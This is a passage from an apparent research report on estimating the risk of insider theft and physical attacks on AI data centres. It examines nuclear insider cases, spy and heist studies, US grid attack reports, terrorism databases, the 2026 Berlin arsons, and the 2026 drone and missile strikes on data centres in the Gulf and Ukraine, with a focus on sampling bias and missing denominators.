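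2. In the remaining cases, somebody secretly removed bulk material, such as powder or liquid, and nobody realised that it was missing.
3. Insiders can remove bulk material unnoticed much more easily than outsiders can, so insiders probably committed these thefts as well.

NuFAD provides a partial test of the first step. About six of its roughly 20 cases with known insiders are sabotage, so at most about 14 of the 18 thefts have a known insider and at least about four do not. Those four don't refute the claim if their circumstances are unknown, but one looks like a counterexample. According to the NuFAD case list, teenagers stole natural uranium in 1994 at Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), the closed city where the Soviet atom bomb was developed.

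The Independent reported the arrest of two unemployed Russians with nearly 10 kilograms of low-grade uranium from Arzamas-16, and The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City* mentions two men caught stealing uranium there. These reports could describe the theft in NuFAD or different ones.

There are three ways to defend the claim against the Sarov case. First, Bunn and Sagan may have meant only weapons-usable material, which excludes natural uranium, although they wrote "nuclear materials" without that restriction. Second, an employee may have helped the thieves without being discovered. Third, a teenager who lived in Sarov could count as an insider, because residents had passes to enter the closed city and most Russians could not get in. The teenager presumably had no authorised access to the uranium, however, and so was an insider only at the outer fence. Data centres also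 have layers of access, so a database of attacks on them should record which layer a person was allowed into.

Even if the first step is true, thefts with "known circumstances" are a biased sample. Insiders are easier to trace than strangers because investigators can work through a staff list, but outsiders are more likely to leave a broken lock or a cut fence, which explains the theft even if nobody is caught. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The sample is also small. If outsiders committed one theft in five, ten explained thefts would still all involve insiders about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10).

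The second step also has an exception if the claim covers low-grade material. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation, reported that Russian police had traced some seized uranium-238 to a container that went missing from Sarov in 1994. Somebody evidently noticed the container was missing, but Bellona didn't identify who took it.

The third step is the most persuasive. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* explains that nearly all the weapons-usable material in known seizures seems to have come from sites that process it in bulk, where staff handle it regularly and can more easily remove small amounts. Suppose that insiders and outsiders each commit 50 thefts, and that plants fail to notice 30 of the insiders' thefts but only five of the outsiders'. Insiders would be responsible for 30 of the 35 unnoticed thefts, or 86 percent.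 That would be good reason to suspect an insider in any one case, but it would not show that insiders were responsible in every case.

The claim is probably close to the truth for weapons-usable material, and it justifies watching staff as closely as the perimeter. Applying it to model weights would be risky, because a thief can reach weights through a network, whereas someone has to carry uranium out of the building.

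### Borrowing cases from spies, casinos and jewel thieves

Camp and Williams (2020) found fewer than ten public case studies of insiders at nuclear sites. NuFAD lists about 20 insider cases, so the shortage is mainly of cases with enough detail to study. Camp and Williams took their seven cases from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Insider Threat Case Studies at Radiological and Nuclear Facilities*, which gives a timeline, a profile of the culprit and an account of the security failures for each. A training handbook from King's College London adds cases from outside the nuclear industry because detailed nuclear cases are scarce.

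Camp and Williams looked to espionage for more. In an earlier paper by Camp and Williams, *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat*, they studied ten spies active between the 1930s and 2001. One was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed American agents to the Soviet Union. Another was the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, who passed documents to Nazi Germany. They asked the same seven questions about each:

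- What position did the person hold?
- What was the motive?
- How did the person come to spy?
- How did they get hold of the information?
- Did colleagues report suspicious behaviour?
- How well did screening and security measures work?
- How did the investigation go?

Money was at least part of the motive in seven of the ten cases, and six of the ten spies volunteered rather than being recruited. Eight obtained the information in the course of their normal duties according to the first paper, and seven according to the second. The papers don't explain the change, but the second adds the valet to the spies who sought wider access. One of the ten, the film producer Boris Morros, had no access to classified information, so he wasn't an insider in the usual sense.

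Camp and Williams then applied the same questions to the seven nuclear and radiological cases, replacing the one about recruitment with one about the decision to act. They found many of the same patterns and concluded that spy cases can help nuclear security staff. Five of the seven nuclear and radiological culprits acted for money, almost the same proportion as among the spies.

The match means less than it appears to. All five insiders who acted for money stole or diverted material, while the other two cases were sabotage, at Koeberg for political reasons and at Doel for unknown ones. The proportion acting for money is therefore the same as the proportion of thefts in the set. If the set had contained two thefts and five acts of sabotage, it could easily have been two in seven. Seven cases are also too few to estimate any proportion precisely. If only 40 percent of all nuclear insiders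 acted for money, a random sample of seven would still include five or more who did about one time in ten.

Camp and Williams chose the spies with the help of counterintelligence professionals to illustrate a range of lessons, so the spies are not a random sample. Their cases can show, for example, that a low-paid servant can do enormous harm, but not how often this happens.

A 2013 Harvard study described by Camp and Williams drew nine recommendations for nuclear sites from interviews with security managers at casinos and pharmaceutical companies, which expect their staff to steal. Its authors acknowledged that these companies can tolerate small thefts when preventing them would cost more than it saves, but nuclear sites cannot. A casino may have enough thefts to calculate a good rate, but that rate would mostly reflect petty theft, which may not rise and fall with serious betrayals.

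In 2015, Sandia researchers also studied 23 attempted and successful high-value heists. Insiders almost always helped find and exploit weaknesses, most often because the thieves had coerced them. Bunn and Sagan cite the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which thieves held the families of two managers and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being a willing participant, but he was acquitted. A database that recorded only whether an insider took part would not separate willing insiders from coerced ones, and a motive field would have no sensible entry for someone acting under threat.

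### The larger collections

*Insider Crime* is the most useful of the larger studies for an analyst, because it describes in detail how Hoffman and colleagues selected their cases. They wanted to understand threats to US nuclear weapons programmes but found too few nuclear crimes to study, so they collected conventional crimes with similar features. They searched two older RAND databases, one of 292 anti-nuclear actions and one of 121 sophisticated or high-value crimes, and added newer cases from the press and other public sources.

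This produced 97 incidents. The researchers dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the crime was unsolved. They then phoned the employers and dropped another 13 because the employers, mostly banks and armoured-car companies worried about bad publicity, would not cooperate. The remaining 62 are therefore crimes that had been discovered and solved, and that the employers were willing to discuss.

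Of the 62 cases collected by Hoffman and colleagues, 43 were theft or robbery, 11 were embezzlement, three were vandalism, three were smuggling and two were other crimes. The three acts of vandalism were the case at the nuclear plant, an arson and a computer virus. If these count as sabotage, sabotage makes up about 5 percent of the cases, compared with 15 percent (12 of 80) in NuFAD. But Hoffman and colleagues drew many of their cases from a database of burglaries and robberies, so the lower share doesn't mean that sabotage is rarer in ordinary businesses.

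Insiders worked with outsiders in 32 of the crimes, with other insiders in 12, and alone in 18. Money was the main motive in all three groups, but less so among those who acted alone, a third of whom had other motives such as frustration with their job or emotional disturbance. The share of conspiracies is large partly because the researchers deliberately included crimes complex enough to need a team.

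The share of crimes involving more than one insider varies between datasets. At least two insiders took part in 20 of the 62 crimes, or about a third, and in eight of those 20 they also had outside accomplices. Bunn and Sagan cite another database in which insider conspiracies made up only about 10 percent of the crimes. They also mention a survey in which no nuclear security expert rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible. By their account, however, one such group tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons facility in 1998.

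The US defence department's research centre on personnel security studied a larger set of spies, covering 150 cases from the 1940s to the early 2000s. Camp and Williams report its finding that money was a motive for 69 percent and the only motive for more than half. CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects cases of insider fraud, sabotage and theft involving computer systems, largely from court records and press reports. Court records are detailed and fairly reliable, but they leave out employees whom a company quietly dismissed.

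Even a government department's internal files may be incomplete. International Energy Associates' *Insider adversary study for the Office of Safeguards and Security* reviewed major and minor insider crimes at the US Department of Energy and found that offices differed in their reporting standards and in how long they kept their files. An office with few recorded crimes may just have thrown more records away.

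| Collection | Cases | How a case gets in | Type of act | Acted at least partly for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp and Williams, nuclear and radiological | 7 | A detailed public account exists | 5 thefts or diversions, 2 sabotage | 5 of 7 |
| Camp and Williams, spies | 10 | Researchers chose it for its lessons | Espionage | 7 of 10 |
| US defence department | 150 | Americans known to have spied | Espionage | 69% |
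| Hoffman and colleagues | 62 | Solved, and the employer agreed to talk | 54 theft or embezzlement, 3 vandalism, 5 other | Most |

### Patterns that recur

Insiders mostly use the access they already have. This was true of seven or eight of the ten spies, most of the nuclear cases, and about 48 of the 62 crimes in *Insider Crime*. It is probably the most reliable of the patterns, because it appears in very different industries and because people who can reach something through their work have little reason to take the extra risk of breaking in. Selection could exaggerate it a little, since some employees who tried to go beyond their access may have been stopped before they did anything worth recording.

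Seniority is a poor guide to who becomes an insider threat. The nuclear cases range from technicians to the director of a factory, and the spies from a valet to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba. Many insiders also came up with the idea themselves. Of the 32 crimes involving outsiders, the insider made the first approach in 12 and the outsider in nine, and the rest are unclear. Wilkinson likewise approached the ANC himself with his stolen plans.

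Money is the usual motive for theft and spying, but there is little reason to expect the same of sabotage. The culprits at San Onofre and Doel remain unknown, and Wilkinson's motive was political. For an AI company, evidence about theft and espionage is therefore more relevant to the risk of stolen weights, while evidence about grievances and political causes is more relevant to the risk of damaged equipment or a corrupted training run.

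Colleagues often notice something wrong beforehand. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure in which 97 percent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or co-workers. Camp and Williams found a healthy habit of reporting in only three of the ten spy cases and in none of the nuclear ones. But hindsight probably inflates the 97 percent figure. After an attack, investigators ask everyone what they remember about the culprit, and an otherwise forgotten argument or strange remark becomes a warning sign.

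### The missing denominator

None of these collections gives the probability that an employee will turn against an employer. For that, an analyst needs

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{employees who turned}}{\text{employees with access} \times \text{years}}$$

The collections list some of the insider incidents but don't count the workers who could have caused one, so they can't give a rate on their own. A fair estimate of the chance that a nuclear worker is a saboteur would have to include the workers at all plants, including those where nothing happened. About 5,000 people were working at the Koeberg site when Wilkinson bombed it, but one in 5,000 is not a fair estimate, because Koeberg is in the record because of the bombing.

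The same gap makes it hard to tell which employees are riskiest. Guards committed 41 percent of the crimes at guarded targets in *Insider Crime*, and Bunn and Sagan cite this figure as a reason not to assume that more guards make a site safer. But guards were more likely than other employees to commit a crime only if they made up less than 41 percent of the staff. If they made up 20 percent, for example, they were almost three times as likely. Hoffman and colleagues point out that guards predominate at armoured-car companies, which supplied several of the cases. They also found that about half of the insiders whose ages they knew were under 30, which might only mean that these employers had many young staff.

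Warning signs have the opposite problem, because the collections leave out people who showed the signs but never attacked. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees, ten of whom commit sabotage in a year. If 97 percent of saboteurs worry their colleagues first, and 5 percent of the other employees also worry someone that year, a list of worrying employees would contain about ten saboteurs and 5,000 others. Only about one person in 500 on the list would be a saboteur, even though the sign precedes almost every attack.

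Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and made militant remarks to co-workers, none of whom apparently reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. The case supports Bunn and Sagan's point that people ignore obvious warning signs. But they mention no sabotage by him at any of the plants, so a database of insider attacks would omit him. To estimate how often remarks like his lead to an attack, an analyst would have to include everyone who made them, including those who aren't known to have attacked.

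Hoffman and colleagues say that their sample is selective and cannot be used to predict which insiders will be dangerous. It is better suited to questions about insiders who have already turned against their organisation, such as whether they are likely to have an accomplice, though the answers still depend on how the researchers chose the cases.

Espionage is where a denominator would be easiest to find, because governments keep records of whom they have cleared to see secrets. Suppose that an average of two million Americans had such access over 55 years, and treat the 150 known spies as if they all came from that group and period:

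$$\frac{150}{2{,}000{,}000 \times 55} \approx 1.4 \text{ per million person-years}$$

At that rate, a company with 1,000 people who could copy its model weights would have one known spy about every 730 years. The true rate is probably higher, because some spies were never caught and many of the two million would not have had access to anything a foreign government badly wanted. Staff who can access a leading model's weights are more like the small minority whom foreign intelligence services actively pursue. A useful rate would have to come from that minority, but governments mostly keep secret how large it is and how many of its members became spies.

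## Attacks on power grids, telecoms and other infrastructure

Power grids and phone networks have far more recorded incidents than nuclear plants. Their substations, pylons and masts are numerous, mostly unguarded, and sometimes the target of local or political anger. A frontier AI campus is better protected than a substation, but it probably has more in common with a substation than with a weapons plant, because it is a civilian site whose neighbours may resent it. At least one group of arsonists has already called for sabotage of data centres.

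### What American power companies report

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries* list emergencies on the American grid back to 2000. Power companies supply the entries on a form long known as OE-417 and now called DOE-417. The current version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, is mandatory, and a company that fails to file it can face fines. It has 27 triggers, including:

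- a physical attack that causes major interruptions, which the company must report within an hour
- a physical attack that could affect the power supply, or vandalism of security equipment (six hours)
- loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour, whatever the cause (six hours)
- damage from actual or suspected deliberate action, or suspicious activity at a facility (roughly one business day)

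Storms and shootings are therefore recorded in the same table. The U.S. Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019) lists a January storm that cut off power to 133,200 customers in the Carolinas next to a physical attack in Michigan. For the attack, the power lost, customers affected and restoration time are all listed as "unknown".

Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) gives the department's counts for 2022 as 80 acts of vandalism, 57 reports of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one act of sabotage. The total is 163, but suspicious activity can mean somebody taking photographs. Counting only physical attacks and sabotage leaves 26 cases, so the choice of categories can change the count by a factor of about six.

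The reports are also little help in working out who was responsible. The department doesn't track how many incidents lead to prosecution, and the current form's list of causes has no entry for insiders. An employee who damaged a transformer on purpose might appear under vandalism, physical attack or "operator action(s)".

In April 2013, somebody fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The attack caused no large blackout, but federal regulators told the industry to write new rules for physical security, according to WCNC Charlotte, a television station in North Carolina. On 3 December 2022, unidentified attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 customers lost power, according to *DOE* (2023) in the trade publication RTO Insider.

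Neither attack would have met the 50,000-customer trigger, so a list of large outages would omit two of the best-known attacks on the American grid. The department's record can include them only because the form has separate triggers for attacks.

### Rising counts

Deliberate physical damage to the bulk power system (large power stations and the high-voltage network) rose by 77 percent in 2022, according to RTO Insider. That could reflect more attacks, more diligent reporting, or both. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), a report by WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, counts 220 physical security incidents there in 2024, up from 107 the year before. But WECC attributes the increase largely to one company, which reported many more minor incidents.

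The American Public Power Association also notes that a recent revision of the form added sub-categories for the causes of some incidents, so anyone comparing years has to check that a category still covers the same things. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that the short deadlines lead to errors and gaps, and that nationwide thresholds can miss smaller but important events.

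Most physical incidents on the power grid do little harm. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) is the industry's clearinghouse for security information and has over 1,900 member and partner organisations, according to congressional testimony by Ball (2025). It grades physical incidents from Level 0 to Level 3. WECC reports that the vast majority in 2024 were Level 1, meaning crime with no effect on the grid, and that much less than 1 percent were Level 3, the most serious level. Even if half a percent were Level 3, an analyst would need about 200 incidents to expect one at that level.

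To turn the counts into a rate, an analyst also needs the number of sites. If the United States had 50,000 substations, 26 attacks in a year would be a rate of about 0.0005 per site-year, or one attack per site every 1,900 years. But that average includes thousands of small substations that few people have any reason to attack. If the attackers had all chosen from the 500 most prominent sites, their rate would be about 0.05, or one attack per site every 19 years. A frontier AI site would be a prominent target, so the average over all substations is probably too low for it.

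### The Maryland figures on terrorism

*Terrorist Attacks Targeting Critical Infrastructure in the United States, 1970-2015* (Miller, 2016) uses START's Global Terrorism Database, which selects cases partly by their purpose, and counts 2,723 terrorist attacks in the country in that period. Of these, 2,055 were on critical infrastructure, a broad category that includes shops, banks, police stations and abortion clinics.

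Halverson and colleagues reprint Miller's figure of 1,986 attacks on critical infrastructure, which comes from a table of deaths and appears to leave out the 69 attacks with an unknown death toll. Nobody died in 93.3 percent of the 1,986 attacks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing account for 89 percent of everyone killed by terrorists in the United States in the period, so the average of 1.3 deaths per attack, taken over all 2,723 attacks, is unrepresentative of nearly all of them.

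Deaths are a poor measure of how severe an attack on a data centre is. A fire that destroys a data hall at night may kill nobody and still cost the owner a great deal of money. The database lists 109 attacks on the energy sector, none of them fatal, which Miller attributes to the attackers' focus on property. We can therefore infer very little from the 93.3 percent figure about how much damage the attacks did.

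Miller's counts for the sectors closest to data centres are tiny: 18 attacks on communications and five on information technology. They also depend on the database's rules. The perpetrators must have acted intentionally, used or threatened violence, and not been a state. The act must also meet at least two of three conditions:

- It had a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- It was meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message to a wider audience.
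- It fell outside international humanitarian law, for example by targeting non-combatants.

The database leaves out plots that nobody attempted, vandalism, and spontaneous violence such as rioting. It would therefore probably omit the attack in which demonstrators burned a data centre in Nepal. Attacks with no claim of responsibility and no suspect, such as the Moore County shooting, are harder to classify because a coder would have to infer a goal or a message from the attack itself.

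Miller also assigned each attack to only one sector, so an attack on a substation meant to shut down a data centre could be counted under energy and not under information technology. The database counts an attack as a success if the tactic worked, so a bomb that goes off is a success even if it does little damage. A success rate from these data therefore doesn't measure how likely attackers are to achieve their goals.

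About 70 percent of the energy attacks took place in the 1970s, and only about three took place between 2011 and 2015. One left-wing group, the New World Liberation Front, carried out more than 20 bombings, mainly against the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Nearly all the other named groups attacked the sector once or twice. The national average attack rate would therefore have been much too low for Pacific Gas and Electric in the 1970s and too high for most other utilities. It would also be much too low for an AI company that became the focus of a similar campaign.

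Counts of attacks by a single movement can also differ widely. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, attributes 239 arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010 to the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. It also cites an FBI estimate of more than 600 criminal acts by such eco-extremists between 1996 and 2002, with over $43 million in damage. The first count averages about 15 a year and the second about 86, a difference at least partly due to the FBI's inclusion of vandalism. The damage averages roughly $70,000 an act, though a few large fires may account for much of it.

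### Phone masts

In the spring of 2020, arsonists set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts in Britain after a false theory linking 5G to the coronavirus spread online. The mobile companies could best count the fires, since they owned or used the masts, but the motive often had to be inferred from the timing or from what people had posted.

Like the Greenpeace breaches at nuclear plants, the mast fires came in a burst that a long-run average would not have predicted. Data centres could face a similar burst of attacks, because a rumour about a site's water or emissions can spread much faster than an incident record can build up. The fires are a poorer guide to how much damage an attack on a data centre would do, because losing a mast affects phone coverage nearby and a replacement costs very little compared with a hall full of AI chips.

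Some telecoms arson is part of a longer political campaign. According to the German broadcaster DW, a "Volcano Group" claimed a 2020 arson attack on a telecommunications research institute in Berlin, which it accused of helping to develop a COVID-19 tracking app. In May 2025 a group of that name claimed another Berlin fire, which affected transformer housings and a radio mast, according to the Berlin Senate (2026). The 2025 fire could therefore count as an attack on the grid, on telecoms, or on both.

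### Suspected sabotage in Europe

The Polish research centre OSW (2026) writes that attacks on German infrastructure are becoming more frequent and that the authorities blame Russia, China and Iran as well as the far left. IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* (2026) quotes a grid security specialist who sees physical attacks on energy infrastructure increasing in other countries that are not at war.

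Research institutes and news organisations keep lists of suspected Russian sabotage in Europe. They usually add a case because officials or researchers have linked it to Russia. The lists can therefore include accidents wrongly blamed on Russia, and they miss covert operations that pass for accidents. Suspicion also raises the count, because police who expect sabotage are more likely to investigate a warehouse fire that they would previously have put down to bad wiring.

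These lists also lack an obvious unit of exposure, because if they combine railways, warehouses and undersea cables, there is no single number of sites to divide the incidents by. They are better evidence that a state is willing to organise or pay for sabotage than of how often saboteurs will attack a given building.

### The Berlin blackout of January 2026

On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, most of them until 7 January, in what was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Volcano Group claimed responsibility. In its statement, the group complained of AI's "insatiable" demand for energy and called on others to sabotage data centres and the chip industry.

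AI was one of many grievances in the statement, along with fossil fuels, arms makers, air travel, villas and golf courses. Coding the arson as an anti-AI attack would exaggerate AI's role, but coding the motive only as environmental would omit the opposition to AI, which matters most to a data centre's owner. This is a good reason to list every stated motive, as the University of Maryland's later codebook does, instead of only the most salient.

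Doubts about the claim of responsibility complicate the coding further. The Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions to the government, reports that the security authorities judged the claim authentic and that a second letter rejected suggestions of Russian involvement. People who said they belonged to the original Volcano Group of 2011 then published a letter distancing themselves from the attack. Computer Weekly points out that nobody can verify who wrote any of these letters, and that the police have never identified anyone who took part in the group's attacks. A careful coder would record "far left, probable", leave the names blank, and move the case to a different list if evidence of Russian involvement emerged.

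The January arson followed the May 2025 fire and a September 2025 fire that left 50,000 Berlin households without power. Leuschner (2025), who chronicles the German energy industry, reports that the September attackers called themselves "some anarchists" and said they were targeting the Adlershof technology park, which they accused of military research. He found their tone similar to that of the Volcano Group that claimed a March 2024 arson attack on a power line near Berlin, under a name calling for Tesla to be shut down.

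Three attacks in just over eight months is a high rate for one city. But if one small group was responsible for all three, the attacks could end if its members were arrested or lost interest. Three separate groups would be harder to stop and would suggest wider support for this kind of sabotage. The shared name doesn't establish whether one group was responsible, because German authorities believe the Volcano Group is decentralised.

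None of these attacks hit an AI site, so they don't belong in a count of attacks on AI data centres, but they are still evidence about attackers' intent and ability. People who wanted to disrupt a technology park and people who objected to AI's use of energy each cut power to tens of thousands of homes.

### Why the lists cannot be added together

Although there are few attacks on data centres to study, these lists do not combine well into one large sample because each has a different criterion for including incidents. A list based on lost service includes storms and equipment failures but misses attacks that don't interrupt service. A list based on crime includes copper theft and trespassing, whatever their effect. A list based on motive leaves out attacks with no stated motive, even those that black out a county.

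Suppose that one region has three such lists for the same year:

- The lost-service list has 40 entries: 38 storms and two attacks.
- The crime list has 90 entries: those two attacks, two failed arsons, and 86 thefts and trespasses.
- The terrorism list has three entries: one of the two attacks that cut the power, and both failed arsons, because in each case somebody claimed responsibility.

The lists add up to 133 incidents but cover only 128 separate events, and only four of those were attempts to damage the grid. Two of the four cut the power, and only one of those two had a known political motive. The right count therefore ranges from one to four, depending on the question.

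An analyst can still combine the lists by matching entries on date and place, so that each event appears once with a note of which lists include it. If the matching shows that few of the attacks that cut power are on the terrorism list, many serious attackers are probably keeping quiet about their motives.

Acts by states are a further problem because the Global Terrorism Database excludes them, while the lists of Russian sabotage are meant to record them. A fire might be in one, both or neither, depending on when the compilers last checked who was responsible. Halverson and colleagues note that the Global Terrorism Database and the Energy Infrastructure Attack Database also have different numbers for attacks on energy targets because their methods differ, though both show these attacks rising worldwide, largely because of regional conflicts.

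Comparing all 163 grid reports with the known incidents at data centres would also be misleading, because US data centres rarely report physical intrusions and are not generally required to do so, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). A fairer comparison would leave out trespassing and suspicious activity and, for both industries, count only attacks large enough to make the news.

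### How the classes compare

The ratings in the last three columns are my judgement of how useful each class is for estimating a given loss at an AI site.

| Class | Frequency | Typical severity | Usual attackers | Damage or shutdown | Covert tampering | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites, worldwide | 80 cases, 1961–2016, including plots | Mostly minor, with a few armed entries | Protesters, militants, criminals, insiders | Fair | Weak | Weak |
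| US power grid | 26 attacks or sabotage among 163 reports in 2022 | Usually no effect on supply, occasionally a large blackout | Often unidentified | Good | Weak | None |
| US terrorism against energy | 109 attacks, 1970–2015 | Property damage, no deaths | Mostly small political groups | Fair | None | None |
| Phone masts | Bursts, such as Britain in 2020 | One mast, local loss of service | Conspiracy believers, anarchists | Fair | None | None |
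| Sabotage in Europe | Depends on attribution | From small fires to a blackout of several days | Far-left groups, suspected state agents | Fair | Weak | None |
| Insiders, all industries | Unknown rate | From petty theft to major espionage | Employees, contractors, guards | Weak | Fair | Fair |

Grid attacks rate highest as a basis for estimating damage because they are frequent, companies have to report them, and the attackers need little skill or organisation. They don't cover military attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which need a separate estimate.

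The column for theft is nearly empty because substations contain nothing worth copying. Insider and espionage cases are more useful for estimating the risk of theft, as are records of computer intrusions, which these lists mostly leave out.

Halverson and colleagues warn against inferring much about nuclear sites from attacks on infrastructure in general, because attacks on nuclear sites are much rarer and involve different attackers. AI data centres fall somewhere between nuclear sites and other infrastructure. They are as exposed to local anger as substations, but a few may become as famous as nuclear plants, and those few could attract attackers who would never target a phone mast.

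## Attacks on data centres and AI companies so far

Until 2026, most of the publicly known crimes against data centres were burglaries. Then Iran, Russia and Ukraine began hitting data centres with drones and missiles. Between March and early December they struck or damaged about 17 sites, according to statements from the owners and the attackers. No public evidence shows that any of these sites hosted frontier AI computing.

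### Burglaries, a bomb plot and a fire

The trade site Data Center Knowledge counts five reported incidents of sabotage or equipment theft at data centres between 2006 and 2016. The article cites no source for this figure, and its writer, an executive at an equipment supplier, also recommends better cages for servers.

The figure probably comes from *A Brief History of Server Room Heists*, a blog post by the hosting company HostDime, though the only evidence is that the number and period match in the two articles. The post counts five major "heists" in ten years: Level 3 and Easynet in Britain in 2006, Verizon in Britain and CI Host in the United States in 2007, and Vodafone in Britain in 2011. If HostDime is the source, all five incidents were thefts, and somebody added the word "sabotage" later. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Data Center Physical Security Threats* also mentions two of the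 five, the Level 3 burglary and the one at Verizon, where the thieves tied up employees.

HostDime's writer did only "a bit of research", and slightly different counting rules would change the total a lot. Press reports in 2007 described the CI Host burglary as the fourth at that Chicago site in about two years, so counting each burglary would raise the total from five to eight. HostDime's post also lists seven thefts of servers or drives from ordinary offices, and including those instead would raise the total from five to 12. The office thefts are arguably more relevant to model weights, because the thieves took machines that held sensitive data, whether or not they wanted the data.

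At least one case of real sabotage falls just outside the period. Data Center Dynamics' *Doctored hardware* describes how protesters against a 2018 French law on university admissions did €300,000 of damage at a university, much of it to IT equipment. Strict inclusion criteria would exclude the case anyway, since the target was a university and not a data centre.

Uptime Institute's *Data center security* (2023), a report from an industry advisory body, calls the lack of incidents "a sign of success". That may be right, but the lack of incidents could also mean that few people had tried to cause one. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how many attempts the sites had stopped. The report also warns that sabotage has become more likely.

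One publicly known attempt was a 2021 plan to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, police arrested Seth Pendley, 28, that April after he tried to get an explosive device from an undercover FBI employee, and he pleaded guilty in June. He had hoped to take down much of the internet and provoke the government into a reaction.

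Under START's scheme for nuclear sites, Pendley's plot is an assault by an outsider, marked "plot only" because he took no action against the site. His guilty plea makes the evidence unusually good. It establishes that he seriously intended to bomb a data centre, but not whether he could have found a working bomb without the FBI's involvement.

Demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in September 2025, the clearest peacetime case of outsiders damaging a site. Crowds also burned government buildings in the wider uprising, so the fire is weak evidence of a particular grievance against data centres. The Berlin arsonists of January 2026 did have such a grievance, but they burned power cables rather than a data centre, so their attack is not counted here.

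### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes AWS reporting structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

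It isn't certain that Iran was aiming at all three sites, or at any of them. AWS described a strike close to the Bahrain site, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone. Help Net Security says Iran targeted the two sites in the UAE, but Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), written just after the strikes, left open whether Iran had meant to hit them.

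START's scheme has no attack type for a military strike. "Assault" comes closest, as it does for the rockets someone fired at the Superphénix reactor from outside the fence. The success variable is harder to code because it depends on what Iran wanted. A database for AI sites would be more useful if it recorded the damage and marked state attackers in a separate field, so that analysts estimating peacetime risk could exclude them.

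The recorded outcome also got much worse over time. In March, AWS estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connectivity. At the end of April, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) still described the outages as temporary. In September, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS told customers that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region at all, or to one of its three "availability zones" in the UAE. (An availability zone is a cluster of one or more data centres in the same area.)

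The Bahrain region kept running after the March strike damaged one zone. It became unavailable in April, after a second zone was disrupted. Reuters does not say whether a new strike caused that disruption, but quotes AWS as saying that the damage spanned more than one zone. Each zone has its own data centres, so the war damaged at least four AWS sites, including the two in the UAE.

Markovic (2026) reports permanent loss of customer data in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS limited the loss by advising customers, starting in March, to move their work elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region went down. AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering the data left behind. It plans another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so this entry may need revising again.

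About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf, and then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE. Stargate is the building programme of OpenAI and its partners, so this is the only threat from a state against a site meant for frontier AI. Help Net Security reports that Iran did not carry out the attack. Under START's rules, a public threat counts as a plot only if there is some sign that the attacker had planned the attack and meant to carry it out, so this one is not counted.

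### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia struck a series of Ukrainian data centres from September 2026. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, lists the ones that Russia's defence ministry has claimed:

- De Novo in Kyiv, New-Telco and United DC, during September
- data centres in Kyiv belonging to Vodafone and Omega Telecom, in late September
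- a data centre belonging to UkrSibbank in Kyiv, in early October
- a data centre in the city of Dnipro, on the night of 2 December

CNews also mentions strikes in late September on an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar and on the Parkovyi telecommunications centre. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* adds a November claim about server rooms at MKM Telecom, at a location the ministry did not disclose. That makes eight data centres, or nine with Parkovyi.

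Almost all the detail about individual strikes comes from Russia, which carried them out. The ministry claims that the Ukrainian military used the sites to process intelligence, but nobody outside Russia has confirmed this. The ministry also has an obvious reason to describe a commercial data centre as a military one. The evidence that there was a campaign is much stronger. Cyprus Mail reports that damage forced some Ukrainian data centres to suspend operations, that one attack temporarily cut off the internet for 100,000 households, and that Ukraine's digital minister said the country was moving its digital infrastructure underground. A coder should therefore rate the campaign as well supported but most of the individual strikes as weakly supported.

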